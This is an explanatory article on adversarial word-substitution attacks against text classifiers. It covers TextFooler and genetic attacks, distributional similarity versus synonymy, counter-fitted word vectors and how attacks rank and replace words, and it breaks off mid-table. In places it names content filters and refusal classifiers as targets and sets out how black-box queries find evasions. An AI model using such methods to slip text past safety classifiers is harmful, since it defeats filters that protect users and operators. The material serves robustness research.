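# Adversarial word substitution against text classifiers using distributional similarity

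## What word substitution does to a text classifier

Adversarial word substitution means replacing a few words in a text with words of similar meaning to make a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, give the wrong answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target classifier, the model under attack, correctly labelled this sentence negative. The attack program, TextFooler, changed three of the twelve words: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The classifier labelled this version positive. Most readers would still take it as a complaint, although "engineered" is less scornful than "contrived".

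### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a function F that takes a text x and returns a label y from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, and use the scores to choose a label. If the labels are mutually exclusive, as positive and negative are, the classifier returns the one with the highest score. If only one category matters, such as spam, the operator sets a threshold and the classifier marks every text that scores above it.

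A word substitution attack changes the scores a classifier gives to each label. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, took a review that called a film's acting, plot and choice of actors "terrible", which their classifier labelled negative with 78.0% confidence. When they replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and changed two minor words, the label became positive with 59.8% confidence, even though "horrific" is, if anything, harsher than "terrible". Since the scores for the two labels add up to 1, the negative score had dropped from 0.78 to about 0.40.

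Misclassifying a film review does little harm, but the same technology runs content filters, which determine whether a site publishes a text, shows it or passes it on. MIT News, in *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you*, names email spam filtering and hate speech flagging as applications that such attacks concern. The forum software Discourse can flag a post automatically when its score in a category such as insult or threat passes that category's threshold. In a GitHub thread about toxicity scores, one reply suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold and adds that the value depends on the user's tolerance for false positives and false negatives. These scores estimate how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. Google's service for rating online comments, a well-known source of such scores, will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement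 and Transition Period*.

A refusal classifier does similar work alongside a language model, the kind of program that powers a chatbot. This separate classifier scores the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if the score is too high. Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for its older PaLM models, includes code that retrieves the reason for a block and, if the reason is safety, the rating and setting that applied.

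Language models also decline requests themselves because their developers trained them to. Unlike a refusal classifier, this trained refusal has no separate score or threshold. It is text that the model writes, so somebody has to read the answer to tell whether the model refused. A request can pass the refusal classifier, and the model can still refuse it. The definitions below apply directly to refusal classifiers but only loosely to trained refusal.

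### The attack as a formal problem

Write the text as a sequence of words, x = ⟨w₁, …, wₙ⟩. Each word w has a candidate set S(w), which holds the words that the attack may put in its place. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, fill S(w) with at most eight words, the nearest ones within a fixed distance of w, where distance means distance between word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words, learned from the contexts in which they occur). The altered texts open to the attacker are then all the combinations:

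S_adv(x) = { ⟨w₁′, …, wₙ′⟩ : wᵢ′ ∈ S(wᵢ) ∪ {wᵢ} for every i }

The attacker looks for a text x′ in this set for which

F(x′) ≠ F(x) = y,

with the further condition that x′ stays similar in meaning to x. Here y is the correct label. The part F(x) = y restricts the attack to texts that the classifier got right in the first place, since a text that it already misjudges needs no attack. The definition has barely moved in recent years. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both use the same set, and both set out to prove the opposite of what the attacker wants, namely that F(x′) = y for every x′ in it.

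Even a short text has many possible altered versions. If each word of a twelve-word sentence has eight candidate substitutes, each position has nine options, counting the original word, and the sentence has 9¹², or about 282 billion, versions. Allowing at most three changes reduces this to 116,960 altered versions. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, include such a cap in their definition of the set and note that the number of versions grows exponentially with it. A defender who wants a guarantee has to account for every version, because an attacker needs only one that works.

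Researchers define the similarity condition in different ways. Jin and colleagues require Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim comes from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and ε is the lowest similarity they accept. Yang and colleagues limit the share of words changed, which is 3/12, or 25%, for the "contrived situations" sentence. This share does not measure changes in meaning, since replacing a word with its opposite counts the same as replacing it with a perfect synonym. The condition therefore works only if S(w) contains good substitutes.

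A valid adversarial example is an altered text that the classifier gets wrong although the meaning and the correct label have stayed the same. A program can check whether F(x′) ≠ F(x), but this establishes only that the classifier's label changed. If a program replaced "amazing" with "awful", the classifier's label would change, and the new label would be right. Even a substitution that preserves meaning can change the correct label in unusual tasks. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

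### Why "imperceptible" has no counterpart in text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can shift many of them by tiny amounts, and a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Such a change is "imperceptible" in a fairly literal sense, and it leaves the correct label unchanged because pictures that look the same to everyone show the same thing.

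Neither point holds for text. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change "contrived" by a tiny amount. Alzantot and colleagues write that "all changes are perceptible", and replacing a single word can drastically alter what a document means. Word vectors are continuous, but using them does not solve the problem, since the attacker must still put an actual word on the page, and a nearby vector may belong to a word that looks odd in the sentence. Some papers on text still describe their alterations as imperceptible, but there the word can only mean that a reader who sees the altered text understands the same thing by it and finds nothing strange. Whether this is true depends on how readers respond, which distances between vectors cannot establish.

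Word substitution replaces individual words in a sentence and keeps its structure. Misspelling attacks change characters inside a word and rely on the reader to correct them mentally, though Yang and colleagues observe that a spell checker can easily undo the change. Insertion attacks add words or short sentences without changing the existing words. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, including its word order, which gives the attacker more freedom but makes the meaning harder to preserve.

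### What the attacker can see

Most of the attacks in this literature assume black-box access. The attacker does not know the target classifier's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and receive the label and the scores. The attacker can use the scores to find substitutions worth keeping even when the label stays the same, such as one that lowers the correct label's score from 0.95 to 0.80.

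An attacker with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, particularly its gradients, which indicate how the score responds to small changes in the input. Jin and colleagues say that choosing which words to attack is trivial in that case. White-box access is also possible outside laboratories. For example, Discourse integrated Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose trained models are on GitHub.

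Under a stricter form of black-box access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, not the scores. Yang and colleagues ran one label-only attack and three score-based attacks against an ordinary, undefended convolutional neural network. On IMDB film reviews, the score-based attacks cut accuracy from 89.7% to between 0.6% and 2.6%, and the label-only attack cut it to 17.7%. On the other two datasets, Yelp ratings and Yahoo! question topics, the label-only attack reduced accuracy about as much as the others. The comparison is rough because the attacks also differ in other ways, but hiding the scores gave little protection in these tests.

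Cutting off queries altogether mattered more. An attacker who cannot query the target model has to alter texts using another model and hope they also fool the target. When Jin and colleagues tried this with IMDB reviews, the target model still labelled 75% to 90% of the altered texts correctly, depending on the pair of models.

### How researchers measure an attack

Three measures recur:

- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an alteration that changes the label.
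- After-attack accuracy is the accuracy that remains once every successful alteration has been applied.
- The share of words changed is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text.

After-attack accuracy equals original accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate. For example, if a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack changes the label of 81 of those 90, the success rate is 81/90, or 90%, and the after-attack accuracy is 9%.

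Jin and colleagues report the following results for TextFooler against BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt for classification. The success rates are calculated from their two accuracy figures.

| Task | Average length (words) | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
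| Film reviews, full (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

These figures are from 2020 and describe the classifiers of that time. A small percentage of a long text is still a fair number of words, so 6.1% of an average IMDB review is about 13 words. The query counts matter outside the laboratory because a service that receives a thousand near-identical texts from one account could detect them. A single accuracy figure can also hide a difference between the two directions of error. On the fake news task, the researchers found it easy to make the classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real. This difference matters for a content filter because only one of these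 errors lets unwanted text through.

The biggest caveat is that a lenient similarity condition makes any attack look strong. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's conditions to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### The four parts of an attack

The attacks in this field share most of their components. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, breaks each one down into a goal, a source of candidates, a set of constraints and a search method. In its example, a BERT classifier rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive at 99%, but rated it negative at 100% when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

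The goal defines success, which here is any label other than the correct one. Researchers call this an untargeted attack; a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label. These are the same when there are only two labels. The source of candidates supplies possible replacements, such as "spotless" for "perfect". It may be a thesaurus, a table of word vectors, or a masked language model, which is trained to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. The constraints throw out candidates that would spoil the text, such as words of a different part of speech or replacements that move the sentence encoder's vector too far. The search method determines which words to try first and how to combine replacements when one is not enough.

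Two attacks can draw candidates from the same source but search through them differently. TextFooler and the older attack by Alzantot and colleagues both take their candidates from the same kind of word vectors. TextFooler works through the sentence one word at a time, starting with the words that influence the score most, whereas the older attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents another evolutionary attack, GAversary. A better search finds more of the label changes that the candidate sets allow, but whether a substitute keeps the meaning of the original word depends on the source of candidates and on the constraints.

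## Distributional similarity and how it differs from synonymy

TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues both look for substitutes among the words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector. This closeness measures distributional similarity, the degree to which two words occur in the same contexts. Synonyms tend to occur in the same contexts, but so do opposites such as "expensive" and "inexpensive", and replacing a word with its opposite reverses the meaning that the attack should preserve.

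### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s. Harris (1954) argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution," meaning that if word A differs more in meaning from B than from C, A's surroundings will often differ more from B's than from C's.

Harris compares "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As a collection of sentences grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same places. The exceptions are mostly sentences about the words themselves, such as a statement that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier title. "Lawyer" shares some of these places, but it would rarely appear in a sentence about having one's eyes examined by the same person for twenty years. Harris defined synonyms as words that have almost identical environments, except chiefly in sentences that contain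 both. For other pairs, the difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the difference in environments. As a practical test, he suggested asking speakers for any word that could replace "oculist", without asking for one that means the same.

The slogan "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?* that textbooks cite Harris and Firth together although their theories differ in many ways. Harris's account covers only how linguistic forms combine, while Firth's also includes the wider setting in which people speak. Word vectors follow Harris because they are computed only from counts of words in text.

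Researchers now usually state the hypothesis more strongly, claiming that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Harris claimed only that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought nobody could establish even that. A correlation allows exceptions, but an attack that replaces words with their nearest distributional neighbours works only if the hypothesis holds for each pair it uses. Harris's own test lets some wrong words through, since a speaker filling the gap in "The ending was ___" might choose either "gripping" or "dull".

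### From counts to vectors

Word vectors make this comparison of surroundings numerical. A program counts how often each word w in a corpus, a large collection of text, occurs near each context word c, for example within two words on either side. This count is #(w, c), the totals for w and c over the corpus are #(w) and #(c), and the total number of word–context pairs is |D|.

Raw counts make poor vectors because very common words swamp them. Nearly every adjective occurs often near "the", which tells us little about any of them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with the one that chance alone would produce:

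PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / ( #(w) · #(c) ) ]

The result is 0 if the pair occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, positive if it occurs more often and negative if less. A pair that never occurs gets the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to replace every negative value with 0, which Levy and Goldberg call positive PMI in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

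The table below uses an invented corpus of film reviews with 10,000 word–context pairs. Each of the five words in the table has a total count of 100, and each of the four context words has a total of 200, so any word would be expected to occur with any context word 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 times by chance. "Gripping" occurs near "plot" 16 times, which is eight times the expected count, so the PMI of the pair is log₂ 8 = 3. Each cell gives the count, followed by the positive PMI in brackets.

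| Word | plot | ending | chase | butter | Cosine with "gripping" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 16 (3) | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | 0 (0) | 1.00 |
| thrilling | 4 (1) | 8 (2) | 16 (3) | 0 (0) | 0.71 |
| dull | 16 (3) | 16 (3) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.94 |
| suspense | 4 (1) | 8 (2) | 8 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.80 |
| popcorn | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 32 (4) | 0.00 |

The bracketed numbers in a row form the word's vector, so "gripping" is (3, 2, 1, 0). The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

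cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / ( |u| · |v| )

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors with negative entries can also have negative cosines, down to −1.

For "gripping" and "thrilling", the products add up to 3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 = 10 and both lengths are √14, so the cosine is 10/14, or 0.71. For "gripping" and "dull", the products add up to 15 and the lengths are √14 and √18, so the cosine is 0.94. The antonym has a higher cosine with "gripping" than the synonym does because the reviewers in this corpus describe plots and endings as gripping or dull, and mostly reserve "thrilling" for chases. I chose the counts to produce this result, but nothing in either formula prevents it, since both use only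 the places where words occur.

### How word2vec and GloVe learn from the same counts

A table for a real vocabulary is enormous. The one Levy and Goldberg built from English Wikipedia had 189,533 words and as many contexts. Two widely used methods, from 2013 and 2014, compress this information into vectors of a few hundred numbers.

The older of the two is skip-gram with negative sampling, which the software package word2vec implements. It gives every word a vector w and every context word a vector c. For each pair that occurs in the corpus, training raises the product w · c, and it also draws k context words at random and lowers the product with those. Levy and Goldberg worked out where this process settles. Write x for w · c and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a single pair, training maximises

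#(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · [ #(w) · #(c) / |D| ] · log σ(−x)

"Gripping" and "plot" have an observed count of 16 and a chance count of 2, so with k = 5 this becomes 16 log σ(x) + 10 log σ(−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = 16/10, or x ≈ 0.47. In general, with natural logarithms, the best value is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Training therefore reconstructs the PMI table with every entry lowered by a constant. When the vectors have few dimensions, the match is only approximate, and errors can be larger for rare pairs than for frequent ones. Words that occur in similar contexts should end up with similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg know of no formal proof that the method maximises the dot product between the vectors of similar words.

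Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, work from the counts directly. Their method looks for word vectors wᵢ, context vectors w̃ⱼ and a constant b for each, such that

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i. The method minimises the squared error and gives less weight to pairs with counts below 100. Its starting point is that ratios of probabilities separate words better than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it was close to 1.

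Word2vec and GloVe calculate word vectors differently, but both get information about meaning only from which words occur together. If two opposites have nearly the same co-occurrence counts, both methods will give them nearly the same vectors.

### Synonyms, associated words and opposites

A high cosine similarity can reflect at least three relations between words: synonymy, association and antonymy. Synonyms, like "cup" and "mug", mean the same or almost the same thing. Associated words, like "coffee" and "cup" or "car" and "petrol", belong to the same situation without being alike. Antonyms have opposite meanings. In a film review, replacing "gripping" with "thrilling" keeps the verdict, replacing it with "suspense" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "dull" reverses both the verdict and the correct label.

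All three relations appear in vectors trained on real text. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of some words. For "expensive" these are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and two of them, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", have the opposite meaning. For "east" they are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast", none of which means east. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports similar GloVe neighbours for "small", including "tiny" and "little", "large" and "big", and "very" and "some".

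Opposites share contexts because, apart from the opposition itself, they have almost everything in common. "Expensive" and "inexpensive" both describe price, apply to restaurants, hotels and shoes, and follow "very" and "surprisingly". *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word. Some contexts favour one word of a pair, such as "steam" for "hot" and "shiver" for "cold", but cosine similarity combines all the contexts, and the shared ones can easily outweigh these few.

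*Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compared strongly contrasting word pairs, synonyms and random pairs, using a measure of distributional similarity other than the cosine. Synonyms scored significantly higher than random pairs, as the distributional hypothesis predicts, but the contrasting pairs had a higher average than the synonyms. A similarity threshold would therefore remove many unrelated words but would not reliably separate synonyms from opposites.

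### SimLex-999

For a long time, the standard tests did not reveal this problem. The instructions for WordSim-353, a popular set of word pairs with human ratings, told raters to treat antonyms as similar. The pair "coffee" and "cup" also has a similarity rating of 6.8 out of 10 in this set. A model's score therefore suffered little if it rated associated words or antonyms as similar.

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a test that separates similarity from association. It has 999 word pairs, of which 666 are nouns, 222 are verbs and 111 are adjectives. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so these are all associated to some degree, whether or not they are similar. The other 99 are unassociated words paired at random. They explained similarity to the 500 raters through synonyms such as "glasses" and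 "spectacles", and warned them that related things, such as a car and a tyre, are not necessarily similar. After exclusions, every pair had ratings from at least 36 people.

The raters had little trouble with the distinction. On a scale up to 10, they gave "vanish" and "disappear" 9.80 and "student" and "pupil" 9.40, but gave "leave" and "enter" 1.38, "smart" and "dumb" 0.60, and "shrink" and "grow" 0.23. When Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the new instructions, the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

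To score a set of vectors, researchers rank the 999 pairs by cosine and by human rating, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The models that Hill and colleagues tried scored between 0.098 and 0.414, and all did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs. Mrkšić and colleagues report 0.41 for GloVe vectors. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.67.

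Hill and colleagues found that vectors learned from grammatical relations, such as which noun an adjective modifies, separated similarity from association better than vectors learned from neighbouring words. Shrinking the window of neighbouring words from ten to two made almost no difference to word2vec. But Mrkšić and colleagues observe that even methods that distinguish similarity from association generally fail to distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Grammatical relations don't reliably separate the two, because antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" modify the same nouns.

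### Counter-fitting

If the counts do not separate opposites, the information has to come from another source, and Mrkšić and colleagues use dictionaries. Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts already trained word vectors so that listed synonyms move closer together and listed antonyms move apart. It needs no new training on text and takes less than two minutes on a laptop. TextFooler chooses its substitutes using vectors adjusted this way.

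The synonym pairs come from the Paraphrase Database, an automatically compiled collection of phrases with related meanings. The antonym pairs come from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, and from pairs that the Paraphrase Database marks as mutually exclusive. For a vocabulary of 76,427 words, this produced 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs.

Counter-fitting measures the distance between two vectors as d = 1 − cos, so vectors pointing the same way have distance 0 and vectors at right angles have distance 1. It then minimises the sum of three terms. In the formulas, a prime marks an adjusted vector.

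The antonym-repel term adds, for every listed antonym pair (u, w),

max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1.0

The margin δ, here 1.0, is the smallest distance between antonyms that incurs no penalty. In the invented film corpus, "gripping" and "dull" have a cosine of 0.94 and therefore a distance of 0.06. If they were listed as antonyms, their penalty would be 1.0 − 0.06 = 0.94. The penalty shrinks as the vectors move apart and reaches zero when they are at a right angle. The method pushes them no further, so antonyms need not end up pointing in opposite directions.

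The synonym-attract term adds, for every listed synonym pair,

max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0

"Gripping" and "thrilling" have a cosine of 0.71 and therefore a distance of 0.29. Because the margin γ is zero, their penalty would equal the full distance and would disappear only if the two vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. The term treats every listed pair as perfect synonyms and cannot represent that one word is stronger or more formal than the other.

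These two terms alone could tear up the rest of the space, including everything useful that the original vectors had captured. The space-preservation term guards against this. For every word i and every word j that was originally within a radius of 0.2 of it, the term adds

max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j))

"Gripping" and "suspense" start at a distance of 0.198, just inside the radius. If the adjustment moved them to 0.298, the penalty would be 0.10. If it moved them to 0.098, the difference would be negative and the penalty zero. The term penalises only original neighbours that move apart. It does not penalise neighbours that move closer together or words from outside the radius that become neighbours.

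As a result, if two opposites appear in neither list and start within the radius, the preservation term penalises moving them further apart, just as it does for good neighbours. The formula does not distinguish mistakes in the original vectors from similarities worth keeping.

Mrkšić and colleagues weighted all three terms equally in their experiments and found that any radius between 0.2 and 0.4 gave much the same quality. The table shows the correlation with SimLex-999 for two sets of starting vectors. Other researchers had already trained one of these sets, Paragram-SL999, on paraphrases to favour similarity over association.

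| Lists used | GloVe | Paragram-SL999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase Database antonyms | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase Database synonyms | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| WordNet antonyms | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.74 |

WordNet's antonyms account for the whole gain on Paragram, which was already trained on the paraphrases, and for more than half of the gain on GloVe. An earlier method called retrofitting, which only pulls similar words together, raised GloVe's score to 0.53 and slightly lowered Paragram's, to 0.68.

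The vectors' final score of 0.74 is below the 0.78 that individual raters reach when both are compared with the average of many people's ratings. The agreement between raters is lower than both scores, at 0.67, because it compares one person with another, and one person's ratings are noisier than an average.

Counter-fitting also improved some pairs that were in neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 pairs that the original Paragram vectors had ranked badly wrong, and counter-fitting repaired eight of them. Five of the eight were unlisted. "Happiness" and "luck" had been too close, while "polite" and "proper", "violent" and "angry", "cat" and "lion", and "laden" and "heavy" had been too far apart. Moving one word can shift others through the chain of listed pairs and preserved neighbours. The other three repaired pairs were the opposites "sunset" and "sunrise", "south" and "north",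 and "go" and "come". All three were listed, so this small sample contains no unlisted opposites that the method separated indirectly.

### What the adjustment leaves undone

Counter-fitting improves the neighbours of "east" by replacing the other points of the compass with "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The neighbours of "expensive" are now "costly", "pricy", "overpriced" and "pricey", but the fifth is "afford", a verb related only by topic. The limits are clearer with "British". "American" and "Australian" are gone, but the new neighbours are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", associated words that mostly could not replace "British" in a sentence.

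Limited coverage is a large part of the difficulty. Even if no word appeared in more than one antonym pair, 12,802 pairs could cover at most 25,604 words, about a third of the vocabulary. The rest have no listed opposite. Words in neither list move only through their neighbours, and they mostly keep the neighbours that the original counts gave them. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced a later method, Attract-Repel, in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*. It compares each listed pair with other nearby or distant words before moving it, and they report that it significantly outperforms counter-fitting. Their multilingual vectors provide an odd example of a neighbour that comes from the counts. The Dutch word for cherries was among the neighbours of "morning", presumably because of a song called "A Morning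 Wish" by a man named Van Krieken.

Counter-fitting also leaves each word with a single vector for all its senses. Two of the pairs it failed to repair were "strength" and "might", and "dumb" and "dense". People rated both pairs as similar because they recognised the relevant sense from the other word in the pair. The vector for "might" probably reflects the verb far more than the noun, and the vector for "dense" probably reflects descriptions of fog and forests more than descriptions of stupidity. The antonym list adds to the problem because Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed.

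In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) used information about contrasting words to improve two kinds of word vectors. They reweighted count-based vectors, which then distinguished antonyms from synonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the part of speech. This was significantly better than standard models but still not reliable. They also added this information to the training of a skip-gram model, whose vectors outperformed the best earlier models on SimLex-999 and at telling antonyms from synonyms.

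### Newer language models

Recent work suggests that cosine similarity is still a poor guide to synonymy in current language models. Unlike GloVe and word2vec, which are about a decade old, these models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. This could in principle solve the problem, because the surrounding words may show which of two opposites the writer meant. However, *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes the construction of a large Turkish synonym graph, cites evidence that vectors from transformers, the networks behind current language models, still place antonyms close together, as well as members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog". The paper concludes that choosing synonyms by a similarity threshold is unreliable.

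*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of synonyms, antonyms and random words at several depths inside three language models. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the first layer showed a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms, which disappeared in later layers. These measurements used words without a surrounding sentence, so they do not show what context might add. The paper also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes could detect antonymy and, in large models, synonymy, although less strongly, so the activations contained information about both relations that cosine similarity did not reveal.

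Synonymy seems to be the harder relation to learn. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models performed persistently poorly on it, and treats this as evidence against the conventional distributional hypothesis. It connects the result with the earlier finding by Hill and colleagues that word vectors capture relatedness more easily than similarity. Language models and word-vector models have little architecture in common, but both learn from the distribution of words alone.

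## How substitutes are chosen and combined

Attacks that use word vectors differ in how many substitutes they allow and how they search among them. A high success rate can come from a long list of substitutes as easily as from an effective search.

### How close a substitute must be

Most attacks of this kind fill the candidate set S(w) with the k words nearest to w, leaving out any whose distance from w is more than δ. Without the distance limit, a word like "popcorn" that has no real synonym would still get k candidates, however distant they were. The limit on number matters in crowded parts of the space, where dozens of words could fall within δ and the attack would have to try them all. Some recent attacks nevertheless set no limit on number. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which targets models that combine images and text, admits every word whose cosine with the original exceeds a threshold.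 It uses a masked language model only for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

Some papers state the limit as a cosine and others as a Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors. For vectors of length 1, a short calculation converts one into the other:

d² = |u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

A distance of 0.5 gives a cosine of 1 − 0.5²/2 = 0.875, while a squared distance of 0.5 gives a cosine of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, a considerably looser limit.

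Alzantot and colleagues give a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5 for their genetic attack, which would require a cosine of at least 0.875. Morris and colleagues give its threshold as a cosine of 0.75. The figures may differ because the program compared 0.5 with the squared distance, which would correspond to a cosine of 0.75, although Morris and colleagues do not say that it did.

For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues report taking the 50 nearest words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give the minimum as 0.5. A comment in TextAttack's implementation also gives 0.5, citing an analysis of the released code and some empirical results.

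| Attack and source of the figure | Minimum cosine | Largest angle | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, according to Morris and colleagues | 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 |
| TextFooler, according to Jin and colleagues | 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 |
| Genetic attack, according to Morris and colleagues | 0.75 | 41° | 0.71 |
| Genetic attack, with 0.5 as a plain distance | 0.875 | 29° | 0.50 |
| Stricter TextFooler by Morris and colleagues | 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 |

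The comparison is approximate because the attacks use different vectors. Alzantot and colleagues applied counter-fitting to GloVe, while TextFooler uses counter-fitted Paragram vectors, so the same cosine similarity does not necessarily mean that words are equally close in meaning.

The word-vector threshold has a large effect on how often an attack succeeds. The stricter TextFooler in the last row, which also has a tighter sentence-encoder check and a grammar checker, succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB reviews. When Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time, the rate rose to 15.0% without the grammar checker, 45.0% without the sentence encoder, and 87.1% without the word-vector threshold. Success rates from attacks with different thresholds are therefore weak evidence of which attack searches better.

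### How TextFooler chooses words

TextFooler first ranks the words in the text by how much the classifier relies on them. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the score for the correct label y falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ)

Here F_y is the classifier's score for label y. If deleting wᵢ changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to I(wᵢ). With two labels, this doubles I(wᵢ), because one score falls by as much as the other rises.

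Suppose a classifier gives the review "The gripping plot carries a modest thriller" a positive score of 0.92. With invented scores, the ranking could look like this:

| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| gripping | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| carries | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| modest | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| thriller | 0.87 | 0.05 |

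Deleting "gripping" lowers the positive score by 0.50 and turns the label negative, so its importance is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. "Modest" has a negative importance because deleting it raises the positive score. TextFooler then excludes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "a") from replacement, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

The attack starts with "gripping", collects up to 50 neighbours above the cosine threshold, and removes those with a different part of speech. This check would also remove "afford" from the counter-fitted neighbours of "expensive", though TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other. TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a sentence encoder to measure the similarity between the text before and after the change. In the example, this similarity must be at least 0.84. The attack uses the classifier's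 scores only for candidates that pass.

| Candidate for "gripping" | Cosine | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| riveting | 0.81 | yes | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| absorbing | 0.72 | yes | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| grip | 0.66 | no | – | – |
| exciting | 0.62 | yes | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| clutching | 0.55 | yes | 0.78 | – |

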